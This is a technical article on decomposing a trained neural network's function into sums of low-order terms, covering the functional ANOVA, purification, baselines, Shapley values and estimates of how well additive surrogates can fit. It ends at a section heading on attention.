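# Extracting a sum of local functions from a trained neural network

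## What is being extracted, and from what

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input may be the fields of a loan application, the amino acids of a protein written as numbers, or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored coefficients, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. A very common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces the output, such as a predicted house price or a score for each category an image might belong to. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit a large set of examples. After training, the weights no longer change, so the network computes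 a fixed function f(x) of its whole input x.

Anyone with the weights can write this function down, but the formula is hard to read because it may contain millions of coefficients and every input reaches the output by paths that it shares with other inputs. The same function, or a close approximation to it, is easier to read as a sum of local functions, each of which depends on only a few parts of the input.

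### The general formula

In symbols, the sum is

$$f(x)=\sum_{S} f_S(x_S)$$

where S is a set of input parts, x_S stands for the values of those parts, and f_S is a function of those values and of nothing else. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, write the same sum out by size: a constant, then one function for each input, one for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a single function of all the inputs together. The number of parts in S is the *order* of the term. An order-one term is a main effect and an order-two term is a pair term. A model that stops at order one is an additive model, or generalized additive model, and one that also has pair terms is an order-two model.

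Three instances:

- A credit score: a constant, plus a function of the length of the credit history, plus a function of the number of accounts, plus a function of the debt burden.
- The energy of a protein: a value for the amino acid at each site, plus a value for the two amino acids at each pair of sites.
- An image classifier's score for "dog": one number for each small patch of the image, added up over all the patches.

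The formula by itself asserts nothing about f, because one of the permitted terms depends on all the inputs and can absorb whatever the others miss. The chapter *Functional Decomposition*, in Christoph Molnar's online book on interpretable machine learning, has a deliberately silly example, in which the main effect of the first input is twice its value plus the number of shoes the reader owns. The all-inputs term then cancels the shoes, and the total still equals the original prediction exactly. A sum says something about a network only when it leaves out the high orders and still comes close. (Even then, amounts can move between the remaining terms without changing the total, so the terms need a further rule to fix them.)

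Leaving out the high orders also makes the sum short enough to read. With 20 input columns, there are 20 main effects and 190 pair terms, but more than a million terms if every order is allowed. Ferrere and colleagues report that orders one and two often captured most of the variance in the model's output on the tabular datasets and model types they tried, but this isn't guaranteed for other networks. Where large groups of inputs act jointly, a low-order sum describes the function incompletely.

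A single unit can produce a high-order term. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. This is the product x₁x₂, a pair term. With ten such inputs and 9 subtracted instead of 1, the unit outputs 1 only when all ten inputs are 1, so it computes their product, a term of order ten. A trained network has many such units stacked in layers. Their high-order parts may cancel or stay small on realistic inputs, or they may not, and nobody can tell which from the network's design.

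### Built, fitted or rewritten

People use the word "additive" for the results of three quite different procedures, and only two of them extract anything from an existing network.

One can build a network that is additive from the start. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2021) gives each input column its own small network, trains these networks together, and adds up their outputs. Plotting each small network's output against its one input then shows completely how the model computes a prediction. The paper's credit-score example works as a set of lookup tables, in which a long credit history adds points, a heavy instalment burden subtracts some, and the total is the prediction.

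This design loses whatever accuracy interactions would have added, and the loss differs between datasets. On the credit-score data, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 4.34 for linear regression, 3.49 for the additive network and 3.32 for an unrestricted network. On California house prices, the errors were 0.728, 0.562 and 0.492. The additive network therefore closed about 83 per cent of the gap between the linear and unrestricted models on the credit-score data, and about 70 per cent on the house prices. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) covers a later variant, the Neural Basis Model, in which the columns share a set of basis functions so that the model needs fewer parameters. Lou, Caruana and colleagues had already proposed adding selected pair terms to additive models in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013), because plain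 additive models were clearly less accurate than models that permit interactions.

A surrogate, by contrast, starts from an already trained network that has no such structure. It is made by distillation, which means feeding the network inputs, recording its outputs, and fitting a simpler model to those outputs. If a lending network gives an applicant a score of 0.83, the surrogate is trained on 0.83, not on whether the applicant later repaid. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) calls the original network the teacher and the additive model the student, and chooses the student's terms to minimise the average squared difference between their predictions. The method only requires querying the network, so it works equally well when the weights are secret or the model is not a neural network.

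A surrogate is different from an additive model trained on the same data as the network, though the two are easy to confuse. Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions* (2026), call the distinction minor, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to describe a particular network. Vidal and Ferry, in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), point out that several models often reach nearly the same accuracy while relying on different features. An additive model trained on the true labels may therefore be as accurate as the network but work differently, in which case its terms would describe the data without explaining the network.

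An algebraic rewriting starts from the weights. Suppose a unit squares its total instead of applying a ReLU. Then

$$(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3)^2=\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2+2\sum_{i<j}w_iw_jx_ix_j$$

and the right-hand side is a sum of main effects and pair terms, with every coefficient read straight off the weights. No fitting takes place, and the equality holds for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. A surrogate carries no such guarantee away from the inputs on which someone has compared it with the network. Exact rewritings are rare, however, because most networks use nonlinear steps that do not expand so neatly.

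Some methods use both the network's weights and fitting. *Detecting Statistical Interactions* (2017) describes a framework that examines a network's weight matrices to find and rank groups of inputs that may interact. It then uses an additive model with interaction terms to choose the cutoff in the ranking. The list of terms comes from the weights, but the terms themselves still have to be fitted.

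### Sums and compositions

The local functions must add up to the network's output, with no nonlinear step after the sum. Many sums inside a network fail this condition because each unit adds up its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to the total. For example, in g(h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂)), the argument of g is a sum of local functions, but the whole expression generally is not.

The most familiar case is the last step of a classifier. A *logit* is a network's raw score for a class (or, in a language model, for a token, which is a word or piece of a word) before a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a network making a yes-or-no decision on a loan starts with a logit of 0 for "yes", which means a probability of 50 per cent. One favourable fact adds 2 to the logit and raises the probability to 88 per cent. A second adds 2 more and raises it to 98 per cent. The two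 facts don't interact in the logit, since each adds 2 regardless of the other, but they do interact in the probability, where the same fact adds 38 percentage points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second. Whether a network is additive can thus depend on which version of its output one decomposes, and anyone making a claim about additivity should say which they used.

Longer compositions are harder to undo. Some researchers replace individual layers of a language model with sparse sums of simpler parts. Each replaced layer is easier to read, but its output feeds the next layer, so the resulting model is a chain of sums. It may be very informative about how the network works without giving the answer as a sum over pieces of the text.

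### Fidelity

A surrogate's *fidelity* is how closely it reproduces the original network. This differs from accuracy, which compares a model with the truth, so a surrogate that repeats every mistake of a bad network has perfect fidelity but poor accuracy.

For numerical outputs, the usual measure is explained variance, R². It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between surrogate and network to the variance of the network's outputs. If that variance is 4 and the average squared difference is 0.4, R² is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9. A surrogate that always predicts the network's average output has an R² of 0.

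For classifiers and language models, many people use top-answer agreement, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network rank the same class or token first. Matching on 930 of 1,000 images, for example, gives 93 per cent.

These two measures can differ widely. A surrogate that doubles every logit agrees with the network on every top answer, yet its R² is zero if the logits average zero. When two classes are nearly tied, a surrogate can have a high R² and still pick a different top answer, because a tiny numerical error is enough to change the winner. Both measures are also averages over some collection of inputs, so a surrogate can score well on them and still make large errors on a small and perhaps important group.

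### Why anyone wants the explicit form

The most common reason is inspection. When each term depends on only one or two inputs, a person can plot it and compare it with what they know. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, went through the plots of an intensive-care mortality model with a doctor. Vidal and Ferry argue that transparent models make errors easier to find, and they warn that explanations produced after the fact, including surrogates, can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. A surrogate's plots are therefore informative about the network only to the extent that the surrogate matches it.

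An explicit sum can also be edited. Agarwal and colleagues shift each function so that it averages zero over the training data, so a user can set an unwanted term to zero without pushing all predictions up or down. If the sum is a surrogate, the edit doesn't change the original network, so it takes effect only if the surrogate is used in the network's place.

Once the terms are tables, a prediction takes a few lookups and additions, which helps in some applications where speed matters. Other calculations also become faster. In *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2025) compute SHAP values, a popular way of dividing a prediction among the inputs, by splitting each term equally among the inputs it contains. This requires the terms to satisfy a certain averaging condition. They report that the method is much faster than the standard SHAP algorithms.

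The most ambitious use is discovery. If a network has learned to predict a physical or biological quantity, the extracted terms might be a law, or at least a candidate for one. *Detecting Statistical Interactions* gives the example of physicists who want to know which factors jointly point to a new elementary particle. But the extracted terms describe the network, so they still need to be tested independently in the world. Enouen and Liu note that mixing up explanations that are true to the model with explanations that are true to the data has caused much confusion, and that a causal claim needs causal assumptions, which the interpretability literature mostly lacks.

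### From Hooker's 2004 paper to the present

Enouen and Liu trace the practice of separating main effects from interactions to Ronald Fisher's 1925 work on agricultural trials. Experiments were expensive, so researchers often assumed that interactions among three or more factors were zero to run fewer of them. With a trained model, researchers don't face this constraint because they can query the model as often as computing time allows.

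Giles Hooker took up this possibility in *Discovering Additive Structure in Black Box Functions*, a paper for the 2004 KDD conference on data mining. He asked how much of a learned function a sum of low-order parts could reproduce, whereas the usual practice was to plot the function against one or two of its inputs. His score for an interaction measures how much is lost by projecting the function onto a space of additive functions that lack that interaction. The low-order parts are worth examining on their own when the loss is small, while a large loss shows where the function depends on many inputs at once.

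In 2007 Hooker extended the decomposition to dependent inputs, for which the usual diagnostics can give too much weight to combinations of values that rarely occur. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (2008), Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues tested for interactions by comparing unrestricted models with restricted ones. Tan and colleagues say that others had distilled black-box models into decision trees as early as the 1990s, but that they themselves were the first to use additive models as the student. Later work makes more use of the trained model. *Meta-ANOVA* (2024) proposes querying a trained model to discard unnecessary interactions before fitting the rest, and *ORACLE* (2025) presents a method for turning a network's outputs into tables of main effects and pair effects.

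The work usually follows the same steps. The first is to decide what counts as a part of the input, which orders to allow and which inputs to average over, because the terms have no definite meaning without these choices. The second is to test whether a sum of the allowed orders can come close to the network, which takes much less work than extracting a sum and finding that it does not fit. The third is the extraction itself, which depends on the kind of network: models of tabular data, protein models, models of forces between atoms, image classifiers and language models have different parts to sum over and allow different methods. The last is to compare the finished sum with the original network, and above all to look for inputs on which the two disagree.

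## Fixing what the terms mean: input parts, order and reference distribution

The choices of input parts, highest order and inputs to average over can change the apparent share of interactions in a network from none to all.

The AND function on two bits, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, shows this. A single ReLU unit computed it in the earlier example.

### Parts and orders

Whether an effect counts as a main effect or a pair term depends on how the input is divided into parts. The AND of two bits looks like a pair term if each bit is a part, but it is a main effect by definition if the two bits together count as one part. A lender who gives the network debt and income in separate columns may find a pair term where a lender who supplies the ratio of debt to income finds a main effect. When a language model receives a long word as two tokens, the word's meaning is a joint effect if the parts are tokens,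 but a main effect if the parts are whole words.

Even a change of coordinates is enough. For any two numbers,

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

so the product is exactly additive if the parts are the sum and the difference of the inputs instead of the inputs themselves.

Capping the order makes the terms easier for a person to read and reduces the number of examples needed to estimate them. Stone (1994), in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products*, studied the best approximation to a function by a sum of functions of at most d variables each. When this approximation is estimated from n random examples, the typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−p/(2p+d)), where p measures how smooth the terms are. The exponent depends on the order d but not on the total number of variables. With p = 2, halving the error takes about 6 times as many examples for main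 effects, 8 times as many for pair terms and 128 times as many for terms of order ten. Unlike most data, a network's outputs contain no random noise, so these figures are a better guide to the trend than to the exact number of examples needed.

High-order interactions are also hard to measure when the function is known. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) used a k-dimensional checkerboard function, which alternates between 0 and 1 and consists of a single interaction of order k. They estimated its terms from averages over 100 to 1,000,000 samples. They measured the order-three interaction precisely. They reliably detected the order-seven interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken far too many samples. With small samples, the estimates included lower-order terms that the function does not have.

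### Moving amounts between terms

We can write the function as a constant, two main effects and a pair term: f = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂). For AND, the obvious choice is f₁₂ = x₁x₂, with every other term zero. Adding 3 to f₁ and subtracting 3 from f₂ changes these terms but not the total for any input.

Whole main effects can move as well. Add x₁/2 to f₁ and subtract it from the pair term, then do the same with x₂/2:

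$$x_1x_2=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{XOR}(x_1,x_2)$$

where XOR is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. Moving x₁ and x₂ in full, instead of half of each, gives x₁ + x₂ − OR(x₁, x₂). So the "interaction" in one and the same function can be AND, minus a half of XOR, or minus OR. This is gauge freedom, a name that comes from physics, and researchers who extract pair terms from protein models meet it in the same form.

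*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that such rewritings can support contradictory readings of one model. In an example from Park and colleagues, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2), so the main effect of x₁ rises in the first version and falls in the second. Separate training runs can also learn different versions, because nothing in the training determines which one to use. Park and colleagues compared their network, whose terms must each average to zero, with two additive networks that lack this rule. When pair terms were allowed, the terms of their network varied least between training runs on all nine datasets. On California house prices, its instability score was 0.035, against 0.071 and 0.075 for the others.

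For AND, one identity covers a whole family of these versions:

$$x_1x_2=b^2+b(x_1-b)+b(x_2-b)+(x_1-b)(x_2-b)$$

It holds for every b. When b = 0, only the pair term is nonzero, and when b = ½, all four terms are. The network's weights and outputs give no reason to prefer one value of b, so it has to be chosen on some other basis.

### The functional ANOVA for independent inputs

The most widely used rule is the functional ANOVA, which Wassily Hoeffding worked out for independent inputs in 1948. It needs a reference distribution, which specifies which inputs occur and how often. Each term may contain only what remains after subtracting the lower-order terms, which are found by averaging over this distribution.

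The construction starts from the average output, f₀ = E[f]. Next, hold x₁ at a given value and average over everything else. The result, E[f | x₁], is a conditional mean, and its distance from the overall average is the main effect:

$$f_1(x_1)=E[f\mid x_1]-f_0$$

For the pair term, hold both inputs, average over the rest and subtract what the lower terms have already supplied:

$$f_{12}(x_1,x_2)=E[f\mid x_1,x_2]-f_1(x_1)-f_2(x_2)-f_0$$

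and so on upwards. At every stage the conditional mean for a set S equals the sum of all the terms inside S. Solving these equations for the terms gives the inclusion–exclusion formula

$$f_S(x_S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,E[f\mid x_T]$$

where |S| is the number of parts in S. For a pair it reads: the mean with both held, minus the two means with one held, plus the overall mean.

Suppose the two bits are independent and each equals 1 with probability q. The average of AND is then q². If x₁ is 1, the output is 1 with probability q, and if x₁ is 0, the output is 0, so E[f | x₁] = qx₁. Subtracting the average gives the main effect of x₁, q(x₁ − q). The pair term is (x₁ − q)(x₂ − q). This is the identity above with b = q, so the reference distribution determines b.

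Under independence, every term averages to zero over any one of its inputs, so different terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of f. Each main effect has variance q³(1 − q) and the pair term has q²(1 − q)², so the main effects' share of the total is 2q/(1 + q). With fair bits, all three terms have variance 1/16 and the main effects account for 2/3 of the total. For the same function, their share is about 95 per cent when each bit is 1 nine times in ten, and only 18 per cent when each bit is 1 one time in ten. When the bits are nearly always 1, an output of 0 usually means that exactly one bit is 0, and a fixed deduction for each missing bit describes this well. When the bits are nearly always 0, an output of 1 requires both to be 1, a rare coincidence that neither bit predicts alone.

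*Neural-ANOVA* (Limmer, Udluft and Otte, 2024) carries out the construction with a neural network. The hard part is the averaging, which requires integrals over many inputs. The method trains a network so that its mixed partial derivative, taken once with respect to each input, matches the target function. The network is then the integral, and an average over five inputs takes 32 evaluations, compared with the 10,000 or more that the paper cites for a standard numerical method. The test case was the Ishigami function, sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁. The exact decomposition attributes 31 per cent of the variance to x₁, 44 per cent to x₂ and 24 per cent to the pair of x₁ and x₃. The network's estimates were 31, 44 and 26. The main effect of x₃ is zero, so a plot of the average output against x₃ is flat even though x₃ has a substantial effect through its interaction with x₁. The method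 needs a specially trained network, so examining an existing network would require first training a new one on its outputs.

### Purifying a pair term

Often the sum of tables already exists, but the method that fitted it put lower-order effects in the pair terms. Lengerich and colleagues call a pair term pure when main effects cannot account for any of it, and they give a procedure, called purification, that makes the pair terms pure without changing any prediction.

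Take the table of a pair term. Compute the average of each row under the reference distribution, subtract it from the row, and add it to the main effect of the row's variable. Do the same with the columns, and repeat until every row and column averages zero. Then move the average of each main effect into the constant. For AND with fair bits, with x₁ down the side and x₂ across the top, two steps are enough:

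$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&-\tfrac14\\-\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}$$

The last table is (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½). OR gives the same table with the signs reversed. Under fair independent bits, AND and OR therefore have equally strong interactions, and differ in the constant and the sign of the pair term.

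With uniform weights, one pass over the rows and columns is enough. With other weights, correcting the columns can disturb the rows again, so the passes must be repeated. Strong correlation between the inputs slows convergence, but in Lengerich and colleagues' tests nearly all of the correction happened in the first round. The procedure is exact for functions constant within each cell of a table, such as ensembles of decision trees, but a neural network must first be approximated by tables.

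Purification can change what a person concludes from a model. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the unpurified pair term for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and the purified one did not. In an additive model trained to mimic COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, the strength of the main effects varied considerably with the distribution used for purification. Lengerich and colleagues say that the right distribution is the one the data come from. This is reasonable for describing a model's predictions in use, but nobody knows that distribution exactly, so they tried three rough estimates.

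### When the inputs depend on each other

In most real data the inputs are correlated, and the inclusion–exclusion formula then gives the wrong terms. Suppose each bit is still fair but the two agree 80 per cent of the time, so that 00 and 11 each have probability 0.4 and the mixed cases 0.1 each. When x₁ is 1, x₂ is 1 with probability 0.8, so the conditional mean of AND is 0.8x₁. Each bit's main effect now includes some of the other bit's effect, and the pair term subtracts the excess. That term averages −0.24 when x₁ is 1 and +0.24 when x₁ is 0, so it contains a main effect of x₁ with the wrong sign. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues prove in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) that the formula gives the right terms for every function only if the inputs are independent.

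The repair is to keep the requirement and drop the formula. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its own variables:

$$E\big[f_S(x_S)\,g(x_T)\big]=0\quad\text{for every }T\subsetneq S\text{ and every }g$$

The pair term for x₁ and x₂ can't overlap with any function of x₁ alone or of x₂ alone, though the main effects of x₁ and x₂ may overlap with each other. Ferrere and colleagues trace this condition to Stone's 1994 paper. Hooker turned it into an optimisation problem in 2007: among all sums that reproduce f, find the one whose terms obey the condition. (Ferrere and colleagues have since given an explicit set of building blocks for such terms when the inputs are continuous.)

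For the correlated bits, the condition gives a constant of 0.4, main effects of ½(x₁ − ½) and ½(x₂ − ½), and a pair term equal to 0.1 when the bits agree and −0.4 when they differ. The total variance is 0.24. The pair term accounts for 0.04 of this and the main effects together for 0.2, or 83 per cent. The separate variances of the main effects add up to 0.125, and the other 0.075 comes from their correlation with each other. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, therefore define a term's share as its variance plus its covariance with the terms it may be correlated with, divided by the total variance. By this measure, each bit has a share of about 42 per cent and the pair 17 per cent. The shares add up to one, although with other inputs a share can be negative.

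When inputs are correlated, the terms also depend on the cap on the order. Suppose the earlier example of AND on two fair independent bits has a third bit, which AND does not use. This bit is 1 in 90 per cent of the cases where the first two agree and 0 in 90 per cent of those where they differ. With all orders allowed, the third bit gets no term. With only main effects allowed, the best-fitting additive model gives it one, because it stands in for the missing pair term, and the explained variance rises from 67 to 88 per cent. The surrogate then predicts the network better, but it describes the network less accurately because it includes a term for an input the network does not use. With independent inputs this can't happen, because changing the cap doesn't change the remaining terms.

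In the extreme case where the two bits are always equal, AND equals x₁, x₂ and 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂, so main effects carry all the variance but the terms are not unique. Chastaing and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the joint density to stay above a fixed fraction of what it would be if any two groups of inputs were independent. The conditions of Il Idrissi and colleagues are weaker but also exclude identical bits, because one input is then an exact function of another. AND and OR differ only on inputs where the two bits differ. The reference distribution never contains these inputs, so the figure of 100 per cent does not describe the network on them.

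### Measuring from a baseline

There is a way to fix the terms without any averaging. Choose one baseline input, for example all zeros, a blank image or a protein's natural sequence. Let v(T) be the network's output when the parts in T keep their actual values and all others take their baseline values. Then apply inclusion and exclusion to these outputs:

$$f_S(x_S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

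The resulting terms are called Möbius terms in mathematics and Harsanyi dividends in game theory. The formula is the same as for independent inputs, except that v(T) replaces the conditional mean, as if the reference distribution contained only the baseline. It also works with correlated inputs, and computing a pair term takes only four queries of the network.

For AND with a baseline of 00, changing either bit alone leaves the output at 0, so the constant and both main effects are zero and the pair term is the whole function, x₁x₂. With a baseline of 11, the constant is 1, the main effects are x₁ − 1 and x₂ − 1, and the pair term is (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). Both decompositions are again cases of the identity, with b = 0 and b = 1.

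Möbius terms are convenient, but a surrogate that keeps only the low-order ones can fit poorly. For the AND of two bits with the zero baseline, the terms up to order one predict 0 everywhere. On fair independent bits this gives an R² of −1/3, worse than always predicting the average, although an additive model with an R² of 2/3 exists. The complete set of Möbius terms is exact, and the terms are useful for describing what happens near the baseline, but dropping the high orders is safe only after checking that they are small.

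### The Fourier form for on/off inputs

When every part is either on or off, for instance a word that is either present or masked, the functional ANOVA under fair independent bits has an especially simple form. Replace each bit by a sign, s = 2x − 1, which is +1 for on and −1 for off. Every function of the bits is then a sum of products of signs, each with one coefficient:

$$f=\sum_S c_S\prod_{i\in S}s_i,\qquad c_S=E\Big[f\prod_{i\in S}s_i\Big]$$

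This is the Fourier form. AND becomes ¼ + ¼s₁ + ¼s₂ + ¼s₁s₂, and the variance of each non-constant term is its squared coefficient, which is 1/16 for all three. Lengerich and colleagues point out that statisticians have long used the same coding in regressions under the name "effect coding".

A function with very few terms in the Möbius form can have very many in the Fourier form, and vice versa. With a zero baseline, the AND of ten bits has one Möbius term, of order ten. Its Fourier form has 1,024 terms of equal size, and the ten main effects carry about 1 per cent of the variance. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the ten bits are on, has one Fourier term besides the constant but 1,023 Möbius terms. Whether a method that looks for a small number of interactions succeeds therefore depends partly on which form it uses.

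### How Shapley values share out the terms

The SHAP values mentioned earlier are a form of Shapley values, and their equal split of each term is, in symbols,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|}$$

For AND at the input 11, a zero baseline gives a pair term of 1, so each bit's score is ½. If the bits are independent and fair, each score is 3/8, the sum of the bit's main effect of ¼ and half of the pair term of ¼. If the bits are independent and each is 1 with probability 0.9, each score is 0.095. Bordt and von Luxburg note that nobody can tell from these scores whether the model contains main effects or complicated interactions, and that an input can score zero while taking part in several interactions of opposite sign.

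They also prove a one-to-one correspondence between decompositions into terms and value functions, which are the usual starting point for defining Shapley values. A value function assigns an output when only some of the inputs are known. For the correspondence to hold, it must give the full output when all inputs are known and otherwise depend only on the known ones. The inclusion–exclusion formula then converts it into its decomposition. Anyone who picks a version of Shapley values therefore also picks a gauge, usually without saying so.

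Shapley values can recover an additive model exactly. If the network is a sum of main effects, the Shapley value of each input equals its main effect, shifted to average zero. Bordt and von Luxburg extend this to order n with generalised Shapley values that also score groups of up to n inputs. The result holds if the value function sets the known inputs and draws the rest from their overall distribution, whatever the known values are. If it uses conditional means instead, the inputs have to be independent. For example, suppose a network outputs x₁ and its inputs are the two bits that agree 80 per cent of the time. At the input 11, conditional means give x₂ a score of 0.15, although the network does not use it, because knowing x₂ helps to predict x₁. Drawing the other inputs independently gives x₂ a score of zero, but requires querying the network on combinations that may never occur in the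 data.

### One function, six answers

The table collects the results for AND, with each bit as a part and pair terms allowed.

| Reference | Constant | Main effect of x₁ | Share of variance in main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bits, 1 with probability 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1(x₁ − 0.1) | 18% |
| Independent fair bits | 0.25 | 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) | 67% |
| Fair bits that agree 80% of the time | 0.40 | 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) | 83% |
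| Independent bits, 1 with probability 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9(x₁ − 0.9) | 95% |
| Identical fair bits | 0.50 | not unique | 100% |
| All-zero baseline | 0 | 0 | none: the function is one pair term |

We can't say how additive a network is until we specify the input parts, the highest order and the reference distribution or baseline. Comparisons between networks also depend on these choices. Two networks may compute the same function even if one scores 95 per cent on its own training data and the other scores 67 per cent on uniformly random inputs.

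## Testing in advance whether a low-order sum can fit

The best fit a low-order sum can achieve to a network depends only on the network's function and the reference distribution, so one can estimate it before building a surrogate. If the inputs are independent, the terms of the functional ANOVA are uncorrelated, and the best sum of terms up to order m is the functional ANOVA without its higher-order terms. Its R² is the share of the output's variance that comes from terms of orders one to m. A better fitting method or more data can bring a surrogate up to this R² but not above it.

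### The AND and the parity of many bits

For some functions the ceiling has an exact formula. Take the AND of n independent bits, each 1 with probability p. Writing each bit as p + (xᵢ − p) and multiplying out gives one term for every set of bits, and a term with k bits has variance p²ⁿrᵏ, where r = (1 − p)/p. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k bits out of n, so the share of variance at order k is

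$$c_k=\frac{C(n,k)\,r^k}{(1+r)^n-1}$$

For ten bits this gives the following shares. The last column is the average order, with each order weighted by its share.

| Probability of a 1 | Main effects | Pair terms | Together | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 4.4% | 5.4% | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 59.5% | 29.7% | 89.2% | 1.5 |

A surrogate with all 10 main effects and all 45 pair terms can explain only about 5 per cent of the variance when each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but about 89 per cent when each bit is 1 with probability 0.9.

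A test on a small sample can miss the problem. With fair bits the AND outputs 1 on one input in 1,024, so a sample of 300 inputs has about a 75 per cent chance of containing no such input. A constant then fits the sample perfectly.

The parity of n fair bits is even harder to fit with a low-order sum. Its only Fourier term besides the constant has order n, so the lower orders explain none of its variance. With ten bits, knowing nine doesn't help predict the parity, because the tenth is equally likely to preserve or flip it. So even a surrogate with all 1,022 terms of orders one to nine can't achieve an R² above zero. This too depends on the reference distribution: if each of the ten bits is 1 with probability 0.9, orders one and two together explain about 23 per cent of the variance.

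### Measuring the order of a real network

Nobody has such a formula for a trained network, but the variances can be estimated by querying it. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, give identities for the variance of the terms that don't require computing the terms. If two inputs share the value of one part and are independent in all the others, the covariance of the network's outputs on them is the variance of that part's main effect. For the AND of two fair bits, both outputs are 1 with probability 1/8 and the product of their means is 1/16, so the covariance is 1/16, as the earlier calculation found. Adding up these covariances over all parts and dividing by the output's variance gives c₁, the ceiling for every additive surrogate. The variances of pair terms can be estimated in the same way, but there are many more of them.

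A cheaper summary is the mean dimension, which is the average order in the table above:

$$\nu=\sum_k k\,c_k=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_j \tfrac12\,E\big[(f(x)-f(x^{(j)}))^2\big]$$

Here σ² is the variance of the output, and x⁽ʲ⁾ is the input x with part j redrawn. The formula works because redrawing a part affects every term that contains it, so a term of order k contributes to the sum k times. An additive function has a mean dimension of 1, and the parity of n fair bits has a mean dimension of n.

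The mean dimension ν also gives a lower bound on how well the best order-m sum fits. Variance above order m counts at least m + 1 times in ν, and the rest counts at least once, so the R² of that sum must be at least (m + 1 − ν)/m. For the ten-bit AND with p = 0.9, the bound for an order-two sum is 73 per cent, but the best one reaches 89 per cent.

With d parts and N changes to each, the straightforward method takes 2Nd queries. Changing the parts in turn and reusing each output for the next comparison takes Nd + 1. Hoyt and Owen found that the second method is not always better, because reusing outputs can correlate the errors, especially when the function is a product of factors that occasionally take extreme values.

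They applied the method to a network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. The scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities had mean dimensions between 1.35 and 2.0. By the bound above, an additive model can explain at least 65 per cent of the variance of a score at the low end of this range. At the high end, the lower bound is zero for an additive model and 50 per cent for an order-two model, but interactions of 100 or more pixels can account for at most about 1 per cent of the variance. These figures assume that the pixels are independent, and the pixels of real handwriting are far from independent.

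Redrawing one pixel realistically would require its distribution given all the others, which nobody knows for real images. In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024) therefore measured the mean dimension on random fair bits. They found that it peaks when a network is just large enough to fit its training data, and falls as the network grows further. A large network may thus be easier to approximate with a low-order sum than a smaller one on random bits, but this may not carry over to realistic inputs.

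### Fitting before the last nonlinearity

In the loan example, a plain sum in the logit became an interaction in the probability. The highest order of interaction depends on the last step, g, which acts on the sum. If g is a polynomial of degree m, multiplying it out gives terms that each involve at most m different inputs, so the order is at most m. The exponential function and the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability, are not polynomials and in general create terms of all orders.

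For example, if each of ten fair bits doubles the output when it is on, then f = 2^(x₁ + … + x₁₀). The formula for the AND holds for any product of independent factors with the same mean and variance, with r equal to the variance divided by the squared mean. Each factor here is 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25, so r is 1/9, the same as for the AND with p = 0.9. Main effects therefore account for 59 per cent of the variance, pair terms for 30 per cent and higher orders for 11 per cent. But the logarithm of f to base 2 is x₁ + … + x₁₀, so main effects account for all of its variance.

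Statisticians call the logarithm in this example a link function, meaning a function applied to the output before fitting a sum. For a yes-or-no classifier, the usual link is log(p/(1 − p)), which turns the probability back into the logit. Anyone with access to the network's scores can skip this step and fit them directly. The fit then minimises errors in the logit, which differ from errors in the probability, so both are worth checking.

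A link function works only if the last step is reversible. The majority vote of three signs is the sign of a plain sum, and

$$\operatorname{sign}(s_1+s_2+s_3)=\tfrac12(s_1+s_2+s_3)-\tfrac12 s_1s_2s_3$$

With fair bits, a quarter of the variance is at order three. The output takes only two values, so no function of it can recover the sum. One has to read the sum inside the network, before the threshold.

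### Why attention is harder to undo

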